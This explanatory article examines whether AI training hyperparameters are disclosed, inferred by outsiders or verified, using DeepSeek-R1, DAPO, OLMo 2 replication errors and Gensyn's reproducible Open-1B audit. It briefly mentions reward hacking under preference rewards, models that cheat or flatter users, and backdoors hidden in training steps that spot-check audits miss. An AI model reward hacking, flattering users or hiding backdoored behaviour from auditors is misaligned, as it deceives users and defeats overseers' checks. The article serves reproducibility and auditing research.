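The last change brought the largest gain. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a prompt provides no training signal if all 16 responses are right or all are wrong. This becomes common as the model improves, since a model that solves a problem 98% of the time will get all 16 responses right in about 72% of groups. The software now keeps sampling until it has a full batch of prompts with mixed results.

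By this count, only 2 of the 20 points came from changing the value of an existing hyperparameter. The other 18 came from changes to the reward, the loss or the choice of prompts. A full list of DeepSeek's hyperparameters might therefore have helped less than its training code.

The individual gains are uncertain, though. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and three of the five gains are smaller than that. The team averaged scores over 32 attempts at the test, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. They report no training seeds. Each gain also depends on the order of the changes. The overall rise from 30 to 50 is much harder to attribute to luck.

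### DeepSeek-R1 before and after peer review

The January 2025 version of the R1 paper gave GRPO's formula but no values for the KL coefficient or the clipping limit. DeepSeek released the model's weights but withheld the training data and code. Elie Bakouch, an engineer on Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, told TechCrunch in *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025) that there was "no open dataset, experiment details, or intermediate models available". The project's announcement, *Open-R1*, treated data, training and scaling as separate gaps and attributed the uncertainty about hyperparameters to the missing training code.

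Nature later published the study after peer review, and DeepSeek revised its preprint. The new text gives settings for almost every stage:

- For the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, it gives the learning rate, KL coefficient, samples per question, batch size, maximum length and number of steps.
- For supervised fine-tuning, the learning rate falls from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ over two to three epochs, with a batch size of 128.
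- For the reward models, the learning rate is 6 × 10⁻⁶ and the batch size is 256, for one epoch.
- For six smaller models that learned from R1's outputs, the starting learning rate ranges from 10⁻⁴ for the smallest to 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the largest.

It isn't clear whether the reviewers asked for these numbers or DeepSeek added them on its own initiative. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to the review by toning down human-like descriptions of the model and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data. The article doesn't mention hyperparameters. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, had co-authored the summarisation replication, so at least one reviewer knew how much such details matter.

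Some of the new values change how one reads the original results. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clipping limit to 10, while the usual value is 0.2. DeepSeek calls this setting crucial because a lower value discards the learning signal from many tokens and a higher one can make training unstable. In the earlier example, a limit of 10 would let a token's probability rise from 1% to 11% before the next set of responses. Few people would have guessed 10, since even Yu and colleagues, who discovered independently that the default was too tight, raised it only to 0.28.

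DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length during R1-Zero's training, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200, and reports that performance and response length jumped as a result. Elsewhere in the paper, it describes a spike in the model's use of the word "wait" after step 8,000, and takes this as a sign that models learn different forms of reflection at different stages. The timing suggests that part of the spike came simply from the model having more room to write. Readers couldn't have considered this explanation without knowing that the limit had changed.

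DeepSeek also disclosed a training detail relevant to safety. R1's second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Readers would not have learned of this limit if DeepSeek had disclosed only the training objective.

The revised paper also makes it possible to compare DeepSeek's run on the 32-billion-parameter model with the attempt to match it.

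| Setting | DeepSeek's run | Yu and colleagues' final run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Responses per prompt | 16 | 16 |
| Responses per round | 8,192, split into 16 updates | 8,192, split into 16 updates |
| KL coefficient | 0.001, with a new reference model every 400 steps | No penalty |
| Clipping limit | Not given for this run | 0.2 below, 0.28 above |
| Maximum length | 32,768 tokens | 20,480 tokens |
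| AIME 2024 score | 47 | 50 |

The batch arrangements are identical. The KL settings are probably closer than they look, since replacing the reference model so often weakens the penalty. The largest known difference is the maximum response length. Yu and colleagues gained nine points from two changes to the handling of overlong responses, and a higher limit would have cut off fewer responses. So a missing hyperparameter may account for more of the 17-point gap than the two points gained from clipping.

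The revised text still has gaps. It gives the clipping limit for R1 but not for the 32-billion-parameter run, which other teams were trying to match. The number of training questions is also unclear. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, which DeepSeek equates to 1.6 epochs. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the paper's table of reinforcement learning data lists only about 80,000 reasoning prompts. The table may describe the data for R1 and not for R1-Zero, but readers can't check this without the dataset.

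Outside reactions to the published study differed. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes the view that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* is by a critic whose commentary objected that the training data remained opaque and the results were hard to reproduce. Both reactions are reasonable, since the revision disclosed a lot about settings but much less about data.

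### Did the omissions block replication?

Yu and colleagues arguably failed to replicate DeepSeek's result. Replication means following the published description and getting the same finding. They followed DeepSeek's description, which was incomplete, and scored 17 points lower. Their final system beat DeepSeek's score, but it used a different algorithm. That supports DeepSeek's general claim that reinforcement learning can produce strong reasoning in this model, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's recipe works as described.

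The counterargument is that the omissions only slowed people down. A better result with public code and data appeared about two months after R1's release. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replication studies, concludes that these studies reached comparable performance with similar procedures and fully open data. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) reports that one project, OpenThinker-32B, beat R1 on some benchmarks with 14% of the training data.

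These successes are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Many of the projects, including the first stage of Hugging Face's, fine-tuned a model on reasoning that R1 itself had written. This required access to R1's weights, which DeepSeek had released, but no knowledge of how DeepSeek had trained the model. Other teams can't do this if a developer releases neither the weights nor the training recipe. Similar scores are also weak evidence of similar safety, because two models can do equally well in mathematics but differ in how often they cheat or flatter users. Anyone checking a claim about alignment therefore needs to repeat the training more closely.

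Later work benefited from what Yu and colleagues published in DAPO. *Negative Advantages* follows DAPO in dropping the KL penalty, after also finding that a penalty didn't prevent its own training from collapsing, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the same clipping limits as DAPO. Some people might argue that DeepSeek's secrecy did good, because it pushed other teams to invent better methods and publish them. But if DeepSeek had released its recipe in January, Yu and colleagues could have started at 47 points and tried to improve on that.

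Guessing the settings also costs more for larger models. DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, or about $202,000 at rental prices. A team that needed ten attempts at that scale to find settings that work would spend about $2 million. That is within a company's budget but beyond the budgets of most university groups, which are the most likely to check someone else's safety claim.

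The two replications suggest different causes of failure. For the summarisation experiment, the data and reference code were public, and most of the work involved details that few authors would list as hyperparameters, such as the filler marker. For R1, the hyperparameter values, data and training code were all missing. Contributors to a forum thread on whether DeepSeek-R1 meets the Open Source AI Definition focused on the data and code, and one called the missing code for filtering data and training the model the "secret sauce". A complete configuration file would have included the clipping limit and the maximum length, but not the questions or the program that graded the answers.

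Agent training is also hard to replicate because the environment may behave differently on each run, even when the configuration file is the same. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for working out which steps in a long response earned the reward, notes that an agent's next observation may depend on a web page that has since changed or a service that fails at random. *RECLAIM* warns that rerunning its agents won't reproduce the same transcripts, although others can repeat the grading from saved records. To make such work replicable, researchers would need to save the environment as well as the settings.

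Nobody seems to have measured how much of the R1 gap was due to hyperparameters alone, but the revised paper makes that possible. A team could use DAPO's public code and data to rerun the 30-point baseline with DeepSeek's learning rate, KL settings and maximum length, trying clipping limits of both 0.2 and 10 with several seeds for each. A score of about 47 would mean the missing values had been the main obstacle, while a score still near 30 would more likely be due to the data or the code.

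## Whether outsiders can infer or verify hyperparameters

The teams that tried to match DeepSeek-R1 had to guess the settings DeepSeek left out. In principle, they could have inferred some of them from the traces that training leaves in a model's weights and answers. Researchers have recovered hyperparameters this way from small models, but nobody seems to have recovered a learning rate or KL coefficient from a frontier model. Checking a published value is more realistic, though a complete check is expensive and requires the data and code as well as the settings.

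### Working backwards from a model's answers

In an early attack, *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) trained 10,000 small networks to read handwritten digits, varying the optimizer, the batch size and the architecture. It then trained another network, a metamodel, to predict from a classifier's answers to 100 images how that classifier had been trained. On 1,000 classifiers it had not seen, the metamodel picked the right optimizer 72% of the time and the right batch size 50% of the time. There were three options for each, so random guessing would score 33%. Specially designed images raised the metamodel's accuracy to 79% and 54%.

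Most of the information was in the probabilities that the classifiers gave to each digit. When the metamodel was given only the most likely digit for ordinary images, its accuracy fell to 36% for the optimizer and 35% for the batch size. The team trained every classifier with a learning rate of 0.1, so the experiment couldn't show whether an outsider can infer the learning rate.

The attack needed comparison models trained on the same data as the target. *DREAM* (2023) removes that requirement for image classifiers, but the attacker still has to train many models.

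Another early method uses calculus, and it shows clearly which hyperparameters an outsider could hope to recover. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, consider an objective made of a loss L plus λ times a penalty R on large weights. If training reaches a minimum, the slope there is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta) + \lambda\,\nabla R(\theta) = 0$$

An attacker who knows the weights, the training data and the form of the objective can calculate the gradients of the loss and the penalty. That gives one equation per weight with one unknown, λ, which the attacker estimates by least squares. For example, if the earlier loss of (θ − 3)² has an added penalty of λθ² and training ends at θ = 2.5, the gradients of (θ − 3)² and θ² are −1 and 5, so −1 + 5λ = 0 and λ = 0.2. For several kinds of regression model, the estimates were within 0.01% of the true value.

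The learning rate doesn't appear in this equation because it isn't part of the objective, and every learning rate that reaches the same minimum produces the same weights. The method also assumes that training reached a minimum. Wang and Gong show that the error grows in proportion to the distance from the minimum when that distance is small, but developers of language models usually stop training well before reaching a minimum.

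The same idea could in theory recover a KL coefficient. At the optimum of reward minus a KL penalty, the formula given earlier implies that

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{d(y_1) - d(y_2)}$$

for any two answers with different rewards, where d is the rise in an answer's log-probability over the reference model. But consider the earlier two-answer example with β = 0.1, in which the developer stopped when the rewarded answer had gone from 10% to 50%. The rewards differ by 1 and the values of d by about 2.2, so an outsider would estimate β at 0.46, more than four times too high. The outsider would also need the reward model and the reference model, and developers of closed models publish neither.

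### Reading the weights

An outsider who has the weights can recover more. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 image classifiers with 20,000 to 390,000 weights each, then trained other networks to predict the training settings from those weights. These networks predicted the optimizer, the dataset and the weight initialization method fairly accurately, but not the batch size. Even 5,000 consecutive weights from one classifier contained a lot of information about how it was trained.

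These results may not carry over to language models. Most of the evidence about the optimizer came from bias weights (constants added to a layer's outputs), and some language models have none. The predictions were also choices between categories, and they apparently didn't include the learning rate, which the team drew from a continuous range. So neither study tested the value that readers of a fine-tuning paper most need.

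The choice of optimizer affects the structure of a language model's weights. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) finds that pretraining with Muon spreads the weights' variation more evenly over many directions than pretraining with AdamW. Someone with an open-weight model could plausibly tell which of the two its developer used, if they knew what pattern to expect for that architecture and data. In image generators, *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) found that the overall size of the weights added in fine-tuning predicted the number of training images well.

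Most recent work on language models tries to infer training data rather than hyperparameters. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) predicts the mix of sources in a model's training data and detects which weights were fine-tuned, using small models as stand-ins for real ones. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) identified the subject area of the fine-tuning data for 64% of 36 models from generated text alone. With so few models, the true accuracy could be between about 50% and 78%.

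Disclosed hyperparameters would help outsiders approximate a model's undisclosed training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) looks for data that would be as effective for fine-tuning as the original, and it assumes that the outsider knows the optimizer and the number of steps. A developer that wants to keep its data private therefore has some reason to withhold these settings, even if they have no commercial value.

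#### Different settings, same answers

Some settings can't be recovered from a model's answers even in theory, because different values produce the same model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a tuning method that replaces the learning rate and weight decay with an effective learning rate and the size at which the weights settle. The method assumes that multiplying a weight matrix by a positive number leaves the loss roughly unchanged, since later layers rescale the matrix's output.

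Under that assumption, suppose one developer trains with learning rate η and weight decay λ, while another starts with weights twice as large, doubles η and halves λ. With an optimizer such as AdamW, step size hardly depends on gradient size, so the second developer's steps are twice as large. Weight decay shrinks both models' weights by the same fraction, ηλ, at each step. The second model's weights therefore stay twice as large throughout training, and the two models always give the same answers.

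Real models only approximate this, because some of their weights have no rescaling after them. Someone with access to the weights could also see that one set was larger. But a customer who can only query the model could at best estimate a combination of the two settings.

### What remains unknown for a closed frontier model

Cost is the most obvious obstacle to applying these attacks to a frontier model. Oh and colleagues trained their metamodel on 5,000 classifiers, each of which took about five minutes to train. DeepSeek estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero cost $202,000, so that stage alone would cost about $1 billion for 5,000 such models. An attacker might need only fewer or smaller models, but nobody has shown that a metamodel trained on small language models works on large ones.

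Limited access to a model is a smaller obstacle than the early results suggest. Many companies now reveal little or nothing about a model's probabilities, and the attack on digit classifiers would have failed without them. But a long written answer contains much more information than a single digit. In the fingerprinting study, removing every feature that depended on probabilities changed only one of the 36 predictions.

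Outsiders have extracted some exact information from commercial models. *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that copied the final-layer weights of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Copying those weights doesn't reveal how OpenAI trained them, however. The survey found only a few studies that extract specific properties of language models. *TokenPrint* (2026) measures how closely models are related by comparing their outputs, but it doesn't claim to identify a model's exact origin because outputs can't reliably establish it.

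A modern model has also been through several training stages, each with its own learning rate and number of steps. Later stages change the weights that earlier ones produced, so an outsider would have to separate the effects of each stage. The rule used to select the final configuration is even harder to infer. No examination of the model could distinguish a developer that tried one configuration from one that tried two hundred, because both could release identical weights.

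Outsiders can read the architecture of an open-weight model, but the weights don't provide the learning rate. Raschka (2026), in *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures*, notes that papers on models from industry labs are often less detailed than they used to be, but that shared weights partly make up for this.

An informed guess from published recipes is probably more accurate than any of these attacks. For example, a guess of 10⁻⁶ for the learning rate of a reinforcement learning run would often be close. But guesses fail when a developer does something unusual, as DeepSeek did with its clipping limit, and disclosure would add the most in those cases.

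### Predicting a run from its configuration

In November, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 682 real training runs to test how much a reader can predict from a developer's disclosed configuration. Language models received the first 20% of a run's loss or reward curve, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and forecast the rest. The skill score is 0 for a forecast that repeats the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast.

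| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning losses | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning rewards | 0.43 | 0.13 |

The curve fitter used only the experiment's early curve, yet it did almost as well on losses. The description and code didn't consistently help with smooth loss curves, but they were more useful for reward curves, where they accounted for a third of the best language model's advantage. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail.

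The forecasters saw part of each curve, so these scores overstate what a reader could predict from a configuration alone. The forecasters were also predicting losses and rewards, but a reader of a system card wants to know about behaviour such as flattery or cheating, which is presumably harder to forecast.

Two other results are more favourable to disclosure. The team trained some models with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of the run. From a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ranked all 36 pairs of runs, while picking whichever run was ahead at that point was right 46% of the time. Showing a forecaster related runs also cut its error on loss curves by 39%. A configuration seems most informative to people who can compare it with others, which is an argument for publishing discarded runs too.

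Zhao and colleagues also tested the reverse task, showing models two curves and two anonymised configurations from the same set of experiments and asking which belonged together. Of the nine models, the best five were right more than 80% of the time and three did no better than chance. A developer that publishes detailed training curves may therefore reveal something about its settings, at least to someone who has narrowed them down to two candidates.

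### When the published value is not the one that ran

A configuration file records what a developer asked the software to do. The software may do something else.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model from Ai2, using Ai2's published configuration file. The file sets the weight of the auxiliary z-loss to 10⁻⁵. But the version of the training program used for the repeat never passes that value to the function that calculates the loss, so the function used its default of 10⁻⁴. The z-loss therefore had ten times its configured weight for the whole run.

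This doesn't establish which value Ai2's own run used, because Ai2's saved configuration doesn't record the version of the training program, and Ai2 calculated the loss with a different routine. The difference probably had little effect on the model, because the z-loss is a small part of the total loss. But a reader who copied the value from the file into a table of hyperparameters would have misreported the repeated run.

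The team found other discrepancies in later stages. For supervised fine-tuning, the team's software averaged the loss over tokens by default, while Ai2's logs show that it had summed the loss. The record was weakest for reinforcement learning, even though Ai2's project was fully open. Ai2's commands set the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁷, but its experiment names include 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷. The logged configurations of those runs aren't public, so the team used the value in the commands and couldn't check it.

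A more serious error affected Metis-1.6, a pair of models that one researcher built from scratch. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports that his configuration file named an optimizer called AdaMuon, but the training program never read the name and always used a mixture of plain Muon and AdamW. He had also meant to train the attention layers with Muon, but the program looked for them under the wrong name and trained them with AdamW for all 805 billion tokens of pretraining.

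The loss curve showed no sign of the mistake. Vollmer found it by auditing the program and two saved checkpoints, and he recommends that developers have the software confirm each weight's optimizer when training starts. If he had published the configuration file without the audit, he would have unknowingly misinformed readers.

Both errors were in the code that applies the settings, so a regulator who received only the configuration file would have missed them. Logs of the values actually used would be better evidence. Banaei and colleagues used such logs to confirm that the learning rate was zero for the last 11 updates of their run, which the published settings don't make obvious.

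### What full disclosure made possible

The team at KTH wanted to know whether an outsider can tell that a model was trained on a particular document. Testing this requires two models that differ only in whether their training data included the document. Because Ai2 had published so much about its released model, the team could use that model as one of the two and had to train only the other.

The team randomly chose one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents to insert into the training data. Ai2's data order depends only on a published seed, so the team could reconstruct it and replace 0.135% of the tokens while leaving everything else in place. The team also started from the same checkpoint as Ai2, including the optimizer's running averages.

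Training on a document once raised the log-probability of its text by about 0.022 per token on average. This was enough to detect a collection of documents but rarely a single one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of documents not used in training, the basic test caught only 3.8% of those that were. For a collection, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on it.

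The number of pairs needed depended heavily on the quality of the comparison model. To get the same result, the team needed 14 pairs with another Ai2 run that used a different seed, but 87 with the checkpoint from before mid-training. A copyright holder investigating a model with an unpublished recipe would be closer to the second case, or worse off.

This experiment depended on the data, the seed, the checkpoints and the code as well as the hyperparameters. The hyperparameters were necessary because a second run with a different learning rate would have differed from Ai2's for reasons unrelated to the inserted documents.

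### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Banaei and colleagues did not exactly match Ai2's run outside the inserted documents, and couldn't have expected to, because they used 16 GPUs and Ai2 had used 256. arXiv papers that neither model had trained on were more likely under the new model, by 0.042 per token. The team attributes most of this shift to the other arXiv papers it had inserted, but says differences in how the two runs executed could have contributed.

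Computers store most numbers in training to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding.

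A GPU splits long sums into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the hardware, including the number of GPUs. A different order gives a slightly different result, and these differences can grow over thousands of steps because every update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Common training software has a deterministic mode that makes a computation repeatable on one machine, but another kind of machine may still give a different result.

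A developer that lies about its training recipe is hard to catch if repeating the true recipe gives slightly different weights, because a mismatch then doesn't prove that the developer lied.

Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, lets a verifier check a developer's training record by repeating parts of the run. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records the data and settings used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts the record if the resulting weights match the saved ones within a margin of error. Faking a whole run should be difficult because every checkpoint has to follow from the one before.

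The method provides evidence but not certainty. The margin has to allow for honest rounding differences, so a small dishonest change can fit inside it. A verifier who repeats only part of the run can also miss the part that matters. If a developer cheated in one of 800 segments and the verifier repeated 40 chosen at random, the chance of checking the right one would be 5%. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Their objection is sound, though they work for Gensyn, which offers a competing method.

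### Open-1B

Gensyn aims to remove the margin of error. In September 2026, it released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that it had pretrained on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can repeat a training step on a different kind of computer and should get exactly the same bits.

Gensyn's software library, RepOps, starts by standardising individual calculations. It adds numbers in the same order on every machine, even where another order would be faster. Some chips can multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. Some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps does this on every machine. Each random number depends only on the seed and a position in a sequence, not on how the machine divides its work.

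The training data also has to arrive in the same order regardless of cluster size. Gensyn uses the seed and a list of the data files to define a single numbered sequence of text segments, then distributes them among the available GPUs. Segment 10 goes to GPU 2 in a cluster of 4 GPUs and to GPU 10 in a cluster of 48, but it contributes to the same update either way. The machines then combine their gradients in a fixed order.

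During training, Gensyn saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and published a hash of the model's state at every step. An auditor with one computer loads a checkpoint and does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn, adding their gradients in the prescribed order. The auditor then applies the optimizer's update and compares the hash of the resulting state with the published one.

An ordinary auditor could not repeat the whole run. If one H100 GPU works at an eighth of the speed Gensyn measured for a machine with eight, it would take about 15 minutes to run a typical step and about two and a half years to run all 80,957. Gensyn therefore wants many auditors to check different steps. Until they have collectively checked every step, the run as a whole is not verified, and a developer could still hide something in an unchecked step.

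#### What it cost

Gensyn compared its software with a well-optimised version of the same model in PyTorch, the standard training library, on six machines with 48 GPUs in total.

| Software | Tokens per second | Times slower than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit numbers | 1,136,000 | 1 |
| RepOps, 16-bit numbers | 129,100 | 8.8 |
| RepOps, mostly 8-bit numbers | 217,500 | 5.2 |
| RepOps, mostly 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 169,400 | 6.7 |

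Donaghy and colleagues say training takes about five times as long as with PyTorch. The last row is the fairer comparison, because the released run computed a hash at every step. That run took 27.8 days of active training, and PyTorch would have needed about four at the measured speed. Gensyn expects to remove most of the time spent on hashing by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

The 8-bit numbers saved time but made the model worse. By the end of training, its loss was about 0.2 higher than the PyTorch version's, so it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. Open-1B also averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B scores 31.9 after pretraining. Most of that gap may be due to data, since Ai2 trained on ten times as many tokens. But Gensyn says the overhead of reproducibility was one reason it trained on so few.

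#### What an exact match proves

If the z-loss error had occurred in Open-1B, the auditor would have run the same faulty program, which would have applied the same default value, and the hashes would still have matched. A match proves that the published code and data produced the weights, but not that the configuration file describes what the code did.

An auditor could test for this, though, by changing the z-loss weight in the file and repeating a step. If the hash stays the same, the program isn't using that value. The same test would have exposed the unread optimizer name in Metis-1.6.

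Auditors would learn nothing about the selection rule either. Gensyn describes earlier runs that became unstable, which it fixed before the final version, but the hashes cover only the run it released. An audit shows that no other data was used, but someone still has to examine the 400 billion tokens to determine whether they are harmless.

Auditors also depend on Gensyn's RepOps software, which the company calls proprietary. That is awkward for a project meant to replace trust with verification. Gensyn would also profit if regulators or customers came to expect this kind of audit. If an unrelated team wrote its own implementation and it reproduced the same hashes, that would be good evidence that RepOps works as described.

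### Reinforcement learning and secret recipes

Open-1B covers only pretraining. The method should extend easily to supervised fine-tuning and DPO, because both use a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning is harder because the model generates its own training data.

Timing is a bigger obstacle to reproducing a run than randomness in the model's responses, which a generator like Gensyn's could reproduce. In the repeated OLMo 2 recipe, some GPUs generated responses while others updated the weights, so the version of the model that generated a given response can depend on how fast each machine ran. Rewards that depend on outside services, as in agent training, can also change between runs.

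A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by saving every response, its reward and the version of the model that wrote it. An auditor could then treat the saved responses as fixed data and repeat the update exactly, which would confirm the learning rate, the KL coefficient and the clipping limit. The auditor would still need to check that the model wrote those responses and that the rewards were genuine. They could regenerate a sample of the responses but might have to accept some rewards on trust.

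A public audit needs the data, code and checkpoints that a closed developer wants to keep secret. The developer could instead publish only the hashes and let an auditor with confidential access repeat some steps on the developer's premises. This would also cost less, because an auditor using the developer's own cluster needs results to be reproducible only on that cluster, whereas Gensyn needs identical results across the different computers that members of the public own. The auditor would then have to trust the developer's machines or bring some of its own.

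The full method currently looks too expensive for frontier pretraining. A run that costs $140 million in computing time would cost about $730 million if it took 5.2 times as long. A short fine-tuning run that comes with a safety claim is a more realistic place to start, because it uses far less computation and its hyperparameters can greatly affect behaviour.
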